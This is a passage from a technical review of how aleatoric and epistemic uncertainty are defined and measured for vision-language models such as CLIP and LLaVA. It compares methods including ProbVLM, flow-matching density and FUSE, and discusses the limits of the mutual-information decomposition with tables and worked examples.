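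CLIP maps each image or text to a single point, whereas a probabilistic embedding maps it to a distribution with a centre and a width. The width represents ambiguity in the input, and papers usually call it aleatoric uncertainty. For example, the caption "a bird" fits many photographs, so its embedding should be wide, while the embedding of "a robin on a snow-covered fence post" should be narrow.

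Earlier methods trained a new model from scratch to get such embeddings. *ProbVLM* (2023) keeps a trained model such as CLIP unchanged and adds an adapter that turns each fixed embedding into a distribution whose width varies by input. Training aligns these distributions within each kind of input and between images and their captions. The widths were well calibrated on two general caption datasets and two specialised ones, of birds and flowers. They could also help pick the best of several fine-tuned models for a dataset without labels.

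Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026) report in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* that ProbVLM can also produce an epistemic estimate if dropout is left on and the variation in the embedding is measured across passes. Their compute figures include one pass through CLIP and ten through the adapter, so this variance reflects uncertainty about the adapter's weights and reveals little about gaps in what CLIP itself learned.

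The width of BayesVLM's embeddings, by contrast, comes from how loosely the training data constrains CLIP's last layers, so Baumann and colleagues describe it as model uncertainty. Ju and colleagues nevertheless list BayesVLM as a method for aleatoric uncertainty only, apparently because it also outputs probabilistic embeddings, and leave it out of their comparison of epistemic scores.

*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such methods detect the images that CLIP misclassifies. The table gives the AUROC for one version of CLIP. DTD is a set of photographs of textures.

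| Score | ImageNet | Flowers102 | Food101 | EuroSAT | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus top probability | 0.807 | 0.863 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.770 |
| ProbVLM | 0.502 | 0.431 | 0.529 | 0.427 | 0.466 |
| BayesVLM | 0.794 | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 0.875 | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.911 |

ProbVLM does about as well as guessing. This is less surprising than it looks, because a wide embedding need not mean a wrong label. Dozens of captions might suit a photograph of a robin in a busy garden, and CLIP could still easily choose "robin" from a list of birds. BayesVLM comes slightly below one minus the top probability on every dataset, whereas Lafon and colleagues found it slightly above, so the order of those two seems to depend on the set-up. (The results for a second version of CLIP are harder to trust. On three datasets its baseline figures match SigLIP's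 to every printed digit, which suggests a copying mistake.)

### Density, under both names

Lin and colleagues' own method uses labelled photographs. For each class, it reduces each image embedding to 128 numbers and fits a Gaussian to the results. It then computes the log-density of a new photograph under every class's Gaussian and applies a softmax, which gives a second probability for the label CLIP chose. The uncertainty score is one minus the average of this probability and CLIP's own. For example, CLIP might give robin a probability of 0.9 for a photograph whose embedding is closer to those of sparrows. If the Gaussians give robin only 0.1, the score is 0.5.

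The method beat its rivals on ImageNet with just ten labelled photographs per class. Lin and colleagues looked at examples, such as an ambiguous picture of a Siamese cat, and concluded that the method mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty.

A softmax depends only on the differences between log-densities, so a photograph with log-densities of −10 for robin and −15 for sparrow gets a robin probability of 99.3%, and so does one with −1,000 and −1,005, even though the second photograph looks like neither bird. The score therefore picks out images that lie between classes better than images that lie far from all of them. On ImageNet-A, whose photographs differ greatly from the ImageNet pictures used to fit the Gaussians, its AUROC was 0.688, compared with 0.761 for one minus the top probability.

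Ju and colleagues use density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They estimate how common an embedding is across all classes, reasoning that a model has learned little about regions with few training examples. The training data may not be available, so they embed a million image-caption pairs from a public dataset instead.

All the embeddings have length 1 and so lie on the surface of a sphere. Ju and colleagues estimate their density with a technique called flow matching, which starts from points spread evenly over the sphere and learns a flow that carries them to where the real embeddings are. Each training example is a path along the surface from a random point to a real embedding, and a network learns the velocity $v_t$ along such paths. To score a new image, one runs the flow backwards from its embedding $z$ and adds up how much the flow spread out or crowded together on the way:

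$$\log p(z) = \log p_0 - \int_0^1 \text{div}\, v_t(z_t)\, dt$$

Here $p_0$ is the constant density of the evenly spread points. The divergence, div, is negative where the flow crowds points together, which raises the density. The uncertainty score is $-\log p(z)$. Five steps of the backward flow are enough and add about 6% to the computation of one pass through CLIP.

The score's link to epistemic uncertainty is indirect. Ju and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the variance of an image's embedding over the posterior for the encoder's weights. For small changes to the weights, this variance depends on how sensitive the embedding is to those changes. They argue that training makes the embeddings of common kinds of images less sensitive, and that such images end up in dense regions. But the mathematics behind the first claim holds only on average over the data, and they assume the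 second. They describe the whole argument as motivation for the score, not as a proof.

The table gives CLIP's accuracy on the 10% of images with the lowest uncertainty. The public dataset is Conceptual Captions. "Best simple score" is the best of four simpler measurements of the embedding, such as its length before normalisation.

| Dataset | Density by flow matching | Dropout in CLIP | ProbVLM | Best simple score |
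|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.733 | 0.710 | 0.661 | 0.704 |
| Food101 | 0.904 | 0.877 | 0.887 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.829 |
| ObjectNet | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.559 | 0.714 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.606 | 0.672 |

Flow matching is best on four of the six datasets. But among the 10% of ImageNet photographs that the method rated least uncertain, CLIP still got 27% wrong. The main comparison also leaves out one minus the top probability.

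Ju and colleagues also report a "near-perfect correlation" between uncertainty and error, of at least 0.988 on every dataset. This is a rank correlation between the share of images rejected and the accuracy on the rest. It reaches 1 if accuracy rises at every step, whether from 70% to 71% or from 70% to 99%. A high value therefore does not show that uncertainty tracks errors on individual images. Dropout scored 0.995 on ImageNet, slightly above flow matching's 0.988.

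The density of an image's embedding also does not depend on the question. A photograph of a bird gets the same score whether the candidate labels are "bird" and "fence" or fifty similar species, although CLIP is far more likely to err with the fifty. Like BayesVLM's EU, the score stays low for an unfamiliar species that the encoder embeds near sparrows.

Ju and colleagues acknowledge that density does not distinguish rare subjects from ones the model doesn't know, so the score may flag a rare subject that the model knows well. When they demonstrated data cleaning, the highest scores also went to heavily blurred pictures, the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty.

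### One image token against the rest

The method of Fang and colleagues, called Dropout Decoding, does use the KL form of the mutual-information formula, but its members are the visual tokens of one picture, 576 of them in LLaVA-1.5. Fang and colleagues apply the language model's output layer at the position of each visual token, which gives a distribution $q_i$ over words for that piece of the image. With $\bar q$ for the average over all the tokens, they define

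$$\text{AU}_i = H(q_i), \qquad \text{EU}_i = \text{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \bar q)$$

Averaging the two over the tokens and adding them gives the entropy of $\bar q$, as in the standard formula, but the interpretation differs. Suppose a picture has four tokens. Three show a fence, with probabilities of 0.9 for "fence" and 0.1 for "bird", and the fourth shows a bird, with the probabilities reversed. The average is 0.7 for "fence" and 0.3 for "bird". The bird token then has an EU of 0.794 and each fence token has an EU of 0.116, although the model recognises all four equally well.

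EU here measures how much part of an image stands out. Fang and colleagues interpret it similarly. In their example, tokens with high EU produced specific words such as "Berlin" and "map", while tokens with low EU produced words like "the".

The method then removes high-EU image tokens more often than others, on the grounds that misreading an informative token does the most damage. At each step of the answer, the model predicts the next word from three versions of the image, each with different tokens removed, and uses the majority prediction. An optional first pass protects tokens that match the model's initial prediction from removal.

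On a captioning test, this reduced the share of captions that mention an object not in the picture from 42.2% to 39.8% for LLaVA-1.5, and from 27.9% to 24.5% for another VLM, InstructBLIP. On MMBench, a broad set of questions about images, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 71.9 to 74.0, but the score of its successor, LLaVA-NEXT, fell from 74.6 to 74.3. Voting over several thinned images might help regardless of how the tokens are chosen. Fang and colleagues used EU only to choose tokens, so their results don't show whether a high EU indicates a wrong answer.

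### FUSE: an embedding's width and the spread of answers

*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) combines a probabilistic embedding with repeated sampling of answers. It calls the width of the embedding aleatoric and the spread of the answers epistemic, and merges the two into a single score for how likely the answer is to be wrong.

#### The width as a prior

The width comes from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions. Zhang and Carlone give each image-text pair a position in a 10-dimensional space that represents its meaning. One Gaussian process predicts CLIP's image embedding from this position and another predicts the text embedding. For a new image and question, the two processes return Gaussians with covariance matrices $\Sigma_I$ and $\Sigma_T$ over the 768 coordinates of the embeddings, and a single number summarises their widths:

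$$s = \frac{1}{2 \times 768}\big[\ln\det\Sigma_I + \ln\det\Sigma_T\big]$$

The determinant grows with the volume that a Gaussian covers, so $s$ is large when the embeddings are wide. The uncertainty $u$ of the question has a Gaussian prior, set before the model answers, with mean $m_0 = \alpha_0 + \beta_0 s$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$.

A Gaussian process is usually least certain far from its training examples, so the "aleatoric" width may also reflect how unusual the input is, which Ju and colleagues would call epistemic.

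#### The spread of answers as evidence

The VLM then answers the question 50 times. Each answer has a vector $r_i$, which is the model's last internal state at the answer's final token. After standardising the vectors, Zhang and Carlone compute

$$V = \ln\det S, \qquad S_{ij} = \sqrt{w_i w_j}\; r_i \cdot r_j$$

where the weights $w_i$ give more influence to answers to which the model assigned low probability. The determinant is large when the vectors point in many different directions. For two equally weighted vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $k$, it is $1 - k^2$. Perpendicular vectors give $V = 0$, a similarity of 0.8 gives −1.02, and a similarity of 0.99 gives −3.92.

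Zhang and Carlone assume that the answer vectors follow a Gaussian whose variance is proportional to $e^u$. Then $V$ is approximately normal with mean $a + nu$ and variance $\tau^2$, where $n$ is the number of answers and $a$ and $\tau^2$ have known formulas. The estimate of the uncertainty $u$ from the answers alone is therefore $\hat u = (V - a)/n$, with variance $\tau^2/n^2$.

#### The update

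Bayes' rule for two Gaussians combines the estimates into a weighted average:

$$m_{\text{post}} = \frac{m_0/\sigma_0^2 + \hat u\, n^2/\tau^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n^2/\tau^2}$$

The estimate with the smaller variance gets more weight. If the prior has mean 1 and variance 0.04, and the estimate from the answers is 2 with variance 0.01, the combined mean is 1.8. The final score is this mean plus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. The system abstains when the score exceeds a threshold, which Zhang and Carlone set on 500 held-out examples so that at most 20% of the answers given were wrong.

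The formula may give the prior very little weight. For 50 answers and vectors of about 5,000 numbers, $\tau^2/n^2$ is about 0.000008, so the prior gets less than 1% of the weight unless its standard deviation $\sigma_0$ is below about 0.03.

#### What FUSE achieved

The tests used LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model from 2023, so the figures may not carry over to current VLMs. VQAv2 contains questions about everyday photographs, OKVQA contains questions that need outside knowledge, and AdVQA contains questions written to mislead models. UMPIRE is an earlier score that also measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

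| Score | AUROC, VQAv2 | AUROC, OKVQA | AUROC, AdVQA | ECE, VQAv2 | ECE, OKVQA | ECE, AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| UMPIRE | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 | 0.056 | 0.189 | 0.182 |
| Spread of answers alone | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 | – | – | – |
| Embedding width alone | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 | – | – | – |

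FUSE has the best figures in every column, but it beats UMPIRE only slightly, and most of its success comes from the spread of answers.

The embedding width does worse than guessing. Its AUROC of 0.230 on OKVQA means that right answers usually had wider embeddings than wrong ones. Reversing the score would give 0.770, which is higher than FUSE itself. A negative $\beta_0$ would let FUSE use this, but a wide embedding would then count as a sign of a reliable answer, even though one expects ambiguity to make answers less reliable. Zhang and Carlone also grouped questions by width and found that the error rate rose with the width, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.52, which is hard to reconcile with such low AUROC values.

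It is also unclear how much the prior depends on correctness labels. In the main text, Zhang and Carlone describe fitting $\alpha_0$, $\beta_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ to the model's error rates on labelled questions, but in an appendix they describe fitting them to the spread of answers, without correctness labels. If the main text is right, the prior is partly a trained error predictor, so the comparison with UMPIRE, which needs no training, is less fair. In either case, they used labels to choose the multiple of the standard deviation, picking the one that gave the best AUROC on held-out examples.

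FUSE can also fail when the model repeats a wrong number. LLaVA answered "1940" when asked what year a plane was made, with an uncertainty score of only 0.03. The plane was a Junkers from 1930, and the dataset's answer, 1945, was wrong too.

#### Why the spread counts as epistemic

Zhang and Carlone justify the names with the law of total variance. Write $Z$ for CLIP's embeddings of the image and question, $x$ for the input's position in the 10-dimensional space, and $r$ for an answer vector:

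$$\text{Var}(r \mid Z) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(r \mid x)\big]}_{\text{called epistemic}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big)}_{\text{called aleatoric}}$$

The equation is correct for any random $r$ and $x$, so it doesn't determine which term should be called aleatoric and which epistemic. The model's parameters stay fixed and only the input's meaning $x$ varies between the terms, so the standard formula would count the spread as aleatoric. Hou and colleagues' clarification method uses the same naming as FUSE, and Vashurin and colleagues' objection to that method applies here too.

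### Questions with a label of their own

"Aleatoric" and "epistemic" can also describe questions, without reference to any model's output. *CertainlyUncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 178,000 questions about images built on this basis. The paper calls uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of information and aleatoric if it comes from inherent unpredictability, and divides both into finer categories.

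The questions come in contrasting pairs, one answerable and one not. For some pairs, Chandu and colleagues edited the image to make an answerable question unanswerable. For example, nobody can tell what colour a bird is once it has been painted out of the photograph. For other pairs, they gave a language model the image's caption and had it write both questions.

Uncertainty about the missing bird's colour is epistemic by this definition, because information is lacking. But more training would not help a model answer the question. If several models all spread their probabilities evenly over the possible colours, the standard formula would give a high AU and an EU of zero. Uncertainty about which way the bird will fly next would be aleatoric under either definition.

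Chandu and colleagues also introduced confidence-weighted accuracy, a metric that accounts for the model's confidence as well as whether its answers are right. They report that it correlates well with both accuracy and calibration error.

The tested VLMs did poorly on the uncertain questions. Fine-tuning on the dataset improved their performance and reduced their calibration error. It also helped on other datasets that test whether a model refuses unanswerable questions, while performance on ordinary datasets held steady. These results show how well a model recognises that it should not answer, but not whether AU or EU computed from its predictions would be high on the questions with the matching label.

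### Who uses which name

Because of these differences, readers cannot pool findings about "epistemic uncertainty" across papers. The spread of LLaVA's answers detected errors on VQAv2 with an AUROC of 0.853. Zhang and Carlone call this spread epistemic uncertainty, but it is aleatoric under the standard formula. Averaging results by the authors' labels would therefore put this one in the wrong category, so a reader has to check what each study varied and what it kept fixed.

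| Quantity | Name in the papers | Name under the standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between different models | Epistemic (Vashurin and colleagues) | Epistemic |
| Spread of repeated answers from one fixed model | Epistemic (Zhang and Carlone) | Aleatoric |
| Disagreement between answers to different clarifications of a question | Aleatoric (Hou and colleagues, Walha and colleagues) | Epistemic, if each clarification counts as a member |
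| Uncertainty that remains after clarification | Epistemic (Hou and colleagues, Walha and colleagues) | Aleatoric |
| Embedding width from an adapter | Aleatoric (*ProbVLM*, Zhang and Carlone) | Neither |
| Embedding width from uncertainty about CLIP's last layers | Model uncertainty (Baumann and colleagues), aleatoric (Ju and colleagues) | Epistemic, if sampled layers serve as members |
| Rarity of an image's embedding | Epistemic (Ju and colleagues) | Neither |
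| Fit of an image's embedding to its predicted class | Mainly aleatoric (Lin and colleagues) | Neither |
| Difference between one image token and the average token | Epistemic (Fang and colleagues) | Neither, since the members are parts of one picture |
| Information missing from the picture | Epistemic (Chandu and colleagues) | Aleatoric, if all members are equally unsure |

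## Why the formula does not cleanly separate the two parts

Even when researchers use the standard formula and names, AU can be high for a clear photograph and EU can be low for a model that has learned very little. This happens partly because of how the terms are defined, and partly because most users can run only a few ensemble members and modern networks are so large.

### A model that knows nothing

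*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) checks the formula against properties expected of uncertainty measures. One is that EU should be highest when the model is completely ignorant. A common way to represent ignorance about two labels, before the model has seen any data, is to treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally credible. As with the coin of unknown bias, this gives a TU of 0.693, an AU of 0.5 and an EU of only 0.193. The formula therefore attributes 72% of the ignorant model's uncertainty to the data.

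EU reaches its two-label maximum of 0.693 when half the members assign robin a probability of 1 and the other half assign sparrow a probability of 1. Wimmer and colleagues object that such a model reflects some knowledge, because it excludes every probability in between. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance. TU is the same for conflict and ignorance, because the average prediction is 50/50 in both.

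They also expect EU to stay the same when all the credible probabilities shift by the same amount. It doesn't. If every probability between 0.30 and 0.70 is equally credible, EU is 0.027, and if the range is 0.45 to 0.85, EU is 0.030. (Wimmer and colleagues report a larger gap, 0.04 against 0.08 bits, but direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits.)

The list's requirements also conflict with each other, at least if spreading out must strictly raise EU. EU must be highest under complete ignorance, but it must also rise when beliefs spread out around the same average. We can start with complete ignorance and replace each credible probability with certainty, so that a 0.3 for robin becomes "certainly robin" three times in ten and "certainly sparrow" seven times in ten. The average stays at 50/50, but the beliefs are now as spread out as they can be, half of them certain of robin and half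 certain of sparrow. EU must then be higher for this conflict than for ignorance, so no measure can meet both requirements.

Mutual information passes the spreading test, although Wimmer and colleagues claim that it fails this one too. When members spread out around the same average, their mean entropy drops. AU therefore falls while TU stays fixed, so mutual information rises. Their counterexample compares two sets of beliefs with different averages, 0.70 and 0.50.

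*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) defends mutual information as a measure of how much the uncertainty could fall with more data, citing its record in active learning and experimental design. A single toss reveals little about a coin's bias, so a low EU is correct as a measure of what the next toss would reveal, but it is a poor measure of how much about the bias remains unknown.

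### AU comes from the same model

AU is computed from the members' predicted probabilities, so it may be wrong when they differ from the true ones. Suppose one member gives robin 99%, as if the photograph were clear, and another gives it 50%, as if the photograph were hopelessly blurred. Their entropies are 0.056 and 0.693, and AU is the average, 0.375. If either member's probabilities are correct, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.056 or 0.693, not 0.375.

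Wimmer and colleagues point out that the estimated AU is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The estimate can be trusted only where EU is low, and even then the ensemble members may all share the same mistake.

They also question adding the two parts together. Before any training, TU and EU should arguably both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, subtracting EU from TU leaves an AU of zero, even for a fair coin. They suggest reading TU minus an ideal EU as a lower limit on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

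Wimmer and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They used ten ensemble members, which were either separately trained networks or draws from a Laplace approximation. In three of the four experiments, AU fell as the training data increased from 1% to 100% of the set, even though it should not have, because the pictures were no clearer.

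Wimmer and colleagues then lowered the resolution of the pictures in steps, to 3 × 3 pixels and below. AU rose, as it should, but EU mostly stayed very low even though accuracy fell sharply. They count this against the formula, but a low EU is arguably correct here, since more training cannot bring back missing pixels. With the Laplace approximation on MNIST, EU instead rose at the lowest resolutions, while AU stayed small and even fell at one step.

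In the most informative test, the networks learned to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then labeled artificial shapes that were nearly square. These shapes lie between the classes, so their uncertainty should be mainly aleatoric. This was roughly the result for the separately trained networks, but the Laplace approximation attributed most of the uncertainty to epistemic uncertainty. A user would therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same pictures depending on how the members were produced.

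*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al.) accepts that AU and EU are unreliable and explains what each one estimates. Under certain assumptions, AU estimates how much entropy would remain after unlimited further data, and EU estimates how much that data would remove. The paper tests these estimates on models that are simple enough for exact calculation and certain to find the truth eventually. Even there, the estimates could be far off when data was scarce, because a model that has seen few examples cannot simulate future ones. In some earlier image experiments, it would have been more accurate to assume that all the uncertainty would disappear than to use the estimates.

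Choosing training examples by EU works better than choosing them by TU, even in set-ups where TU is the better estimate of the long-run reduction. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because EU also estimates how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters. In their simple models, EU estimated this more accurately than it estimated the long-run reduction. The short-run estimate is enough for someone who picks a few photographs to label and then retrains, but finding out whether a prediction is uncertain for lack of training requires the long-run one.

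### What a handful of members can express

Having few members limits how high EU can be. Christensen and colleagues showed that EU can't exceed the logarithm of the number of labels or of the number of members, whichever is smaller. With the 1,000 labels of ImageNet and five members, TU can be as high as 6.91, but EU can't exceed 1.61. So if a CLIP user compares five templates on ImageNet and TU is at its maximum, at least three-quarters of it must count as aleatoric.

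The restrictions are easiest to see when every member is completely certain. AU is then zero, and EU depends only on how the members' votes divide. Five members have seven possible divisions:

| Votes for each label | EU |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.500 |
| 3, 2 | 0.673 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.950 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.055 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.332 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.609 |

With five members, TU cannot fall between 0 and 0.500 unless at least one member is uncertain, and an uncertain member adds to AU. Suppose four members are certain of robin and the fifth gives sparrow 10%. The average for sparrow is 2%, so TU is 0.098, AU is 0.065 and EU is 0.033. With two labels, this is the highest EU five members can have at this TU, so at most 34% of the uncertainty can be epistemic. With 50 members, if one were certain of sparrow and the other 49 certain of robin, the average and TU would be the same, but all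 the uncertainty would be epistemic.

The share shrinks further as the average prediction becomes more confident. With five members and two labels, AU must exceed EU whenever TU is below about 0.26. A confident prediction from a small ensemble will therefore look mostly aleatoric, whatever the source of the remaining uncertainty.

Christensen and colleagues describe the edge of the possible region with curves on which at most one member is uncertain, and they prove that these curves are the true edge when there are two labels. If two members are uncertain, moving probability from one to the other can lower AU without changing the average. For example, changing their probabilities for sparrow from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0 and 0.5 leaves TU unchanged but lowers the sum of their entropies from 1.111 to 0.693. For a given TU, AU is therefore lowest when at most one member is uncertain. AU never exceeds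 $\ln 2 / N$ on the curves, which is 0.139 for five members and 0.014 for 50.

For three or more labels, the claim that these curves mark the edge is only a conjecture, though simulations support it. The limit on EU, the values in the table and the $\ln 2 / N$ limit along the curves are proved for any number of labels.

More members relax these restrictions. They also reduce the bias that makes EU too low on average. A statistical correction, the jackknife, reduces this bias without extra members. It recomputes TU with each member left out in turn:

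$$\text{TU}_{\text{corrected}} = N\,H(\bar p) - \frac{N-1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(\bar p_{-i})$$

where $\bar p_{-i}$ is the average without member $i$. AU stays the same, so the whole correction goes to EU. In Christensen and colleagues' experiments it removed most of the apparent growth of EU with the number of members. They warn that it may fail when members are few or very confident, and case B, where four members gave robin 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, is an example. The corrected EU is 0.80, which is impossible with two labels because the maximum is 0.693.

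### Epistemic collapse

In experiments, measured EU often shrinks as networks grow, although a larger network has more parameters to determine from the same training data and would be expected to have more EU. This shrinking, which happens even where the networks have still learned too little, is called epistemic collapse.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of MNIST and CIFAR-10 data. They measured epistemic uncertainty (EU) using ensembles of ten separately trained networks or 30 passes with dropout. On MNIST, EU fell as the networks grew, whatever the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. The large networks were more accurate than small ones trained on the same data, so they were not failing in general.

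Fellaji and Pennerath then tested whether EU could separate familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. Large networks with plenty of training data separated the two well. Large networks with little data and small networks with plenty of data both did worse than guessing, because their EU was lower for the house numbers than for the familiar photographs.

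#### Averages of averages

Kirsch proposes that a large network behaves like an ensemble whose members have already been averaged. Such averaging can turn EU into AU. In Case B, the four separate predictions give an EU of 0.637. Pairing each member that favours robin with one that favours sparrow, and treating each pair's average as a single member, gives two 50/50 predictions, so EU falls to zero and AU rises to 0.693. The result now suggests a blurred photograph instead of an unfamiliar species, although the four networks have not changed.

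The disagreement among all the networks equals the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them. As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the same average, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, arranged in groups of one to twelve. With larger groups, EU on the house numbers shrank and became somewhat worse at separating them from the familiar photographs.

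Single networks may do this internally, but that is less certain. Kirsch hypothesizes that wide layers average over many units much as an ensemble averages over its members, which he calls implicit ensembling. To test this, he took one wide network trained on MNIST and searched for ten different subsets of its weights that each classified the training digits well. An ensemble of these ten subnetworks had nearly as much EU as an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. This is consistent with implicit ensembling, but Kirsch acknowledges that it doesn't prove that averaging causes the collapse.

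He also tried large image classifiers that average over the parts of a picture before choosing a label. Removing that step gives one prediction per part, or 49 for a 7 × 7 grid. For some classifiers, rejecting images by the resulting EU gave better accuracy than rejecting by the original entropy, but calibration was worse. As with different crops, some of this EU may only reflect which part of the picture each prediction comes from.

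Collapse does not always make EU less useful. In Kirsch's MNIST experiments, wider networks had less EU but were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing. That task depends on the order of the scores, which can stay the same when all of them shrink.

#### The 2026 experiments

Christensen and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and MNIST using EfficientNet image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, AU and EU both fell, but EU fell faster, to about 20% of TU in the largest. The researchers link the drop in EU's share to the limits on small ensembles, though they don't claim that this is the only cause. Larger networks make more confident predictions, and when predictions are confident, a small ensemble must have more AU than EU. Adding members to the ensemble raised EU's share again.

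Part of the fall may also reflect a real drop in epistemic uncertainty, since the larger EfficientNets were more accurate and better at detecting classes left out of training. Fellaji and Pennerath's large networks are stronger evidence of a fault, because they were trained on little data and their epistemic uncertainty should plainly have been high.

None of these experiments used a VLM, but the limits for small ensembles still apply to VLMs because they follow from the arithmetic of the formula. Five very confident VLMs that mostly agree will have little EU, whatever they were trained on. Whether VLMs also average internally is unknown. If they do, an ensemble of large VLMs could have little EU about a species that none of them had learned. It would also be risky to compare EU between VLMs of different sizes, or to apply a threshold chosen for a small VLM to a larger one. Internal averaging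 is less relevant when the ensemble members are different templates for one CLIP model, since they all share the same weights.

### Splits from other losses

Entropy is the penalty a forecaster expects under the logarithmic loss, and other losses give other splits. For each loss, TU is the lowest loss a forecaster could expect if the average prediction were correct. AU is the average of the same quantity calculated for each member's prediction. EU is TU minus AU, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) describes as the expected reduction in loss from learning the true probabilities.

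With squared loss, the uncertainty of a prediction is $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$. With zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top label is right, it is one minus the top probability. The table gives EU as a share of TU for two labels.

| Probabilities for robin | Logarithmic | Squared | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from 0 to 1 equally credible | 28% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 92% | 96% | 98% |
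| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 11% | 12% | 0% |

None of these losses counts all of the uncertainty as epistemic under complete ignorance. Zero-one loss comes closest, but it misses any disagreement that leaves the top label unchanged. In the last row, all four members give robin the highest probability, so EU is zero even though those probabilities differ.

Squared loss resolves the objection about shifted probabilities. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which responds to Wimmer and colleagues' criticism, treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Its variance version defines a label's EU as the variance of the members' probabilities, which is the same for the ranges 0.30 to 0.70 and 0.45 to 0.85. Under logarithmic loss, differences near zero count for more. Two members that give robin 0 and 0.10 have an EU of 0.036, while two that give it 0.45 and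 0.55 have an EU of 0.005. Which loss is better depends on whether it matters that one member gives the label zero probability.

Some labels have an order, such as the stages of a disease. Entropy ignores this order, so an even split between "none" and "severe" counts the same as one between "mild" and "moderate". Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, consider numbering the stages from 1 to 4 and using the variance, which is 2.25 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. But this assumes that neighbouring stages are equally far apart. They instead propose reducing the problem to two-label questions and measuring each with either entropy or variance. On 23 datasets of tables, not images, their measures detected errors significantly better than the standard ones.

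#### The term that requires the truth

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that nobody needs a list of desirable properties, because the measures follow once one has chosen a loss. They start from the loss of the true distribution $p^*$ when the labels come from the model. For the logarithmic loss this gives

$$-\sum_c \bar p_c \ln p^*_c = \text{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p^*) + \text{EU} + \text{AU}$$

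The KL term measures how far the average prediction is from the true probabilities. Suppose all the members give robin 99%. If 99% of such birds are robins, the KL term is zero. If only 10% are, it is 2.22. AU and EU add up to 0.056 in both cases. Calling this sum total uncertainty leaves out the term that reflects whether the model is right, and calculating that term requires the true probabilities.

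Alamri and colleagues also show that the same disagreement between models can count as epistemic or aleatoric, depending on how the models are used. If a hospital trains five models and will install one of them, their disagreement is uncertainty about which model the hospital will get, and counts as epistemic. If the hospital installs the average of all five as a single system, the same disagreement becomes part of that system's entropy, which people usually call aleatoric. The label changed in the same way when the four members of case B became two pairs.

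### Comparing members in pairs

Another replacement compares the members with each other instead of with their average. Christensen and colleagues mention it as a measure to which their limits do not extend. It is the average KL divergence over all ordered pairs of members, and it came up in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*. It equals the usual EU plus a second term:

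$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p_j) = \text{EU} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\text{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_j)$$

The extra term can't be negative, so the pairwise measure is never smaller than EU. For the coin of unknown bias, the pairwise measure is 0.5, the same as AU, while EU is 0.193. For case B, the pairwise measure is 2.25, while EU is 0.637.

The pairwise measure has no upper limit. If case B's probabilities were 0.999 and 0.001, EU would rise only from 0.637 to 0.685, but the pairwise measure would rise from 2.25 to 3.45. It would be infinite if both members were completely certain of opposite answers. The pairwise measure can therefore reflect increases in strong conflict that barely change EU, but a single member that gives a label almost no probability can dominate the result. Like EU, it is zero whenever the members agree, even on a wrong answer.

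### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They start with a decision someone has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. They then define uncertainty as the loss that person should expect from the best available choice, given the model's probabilities.

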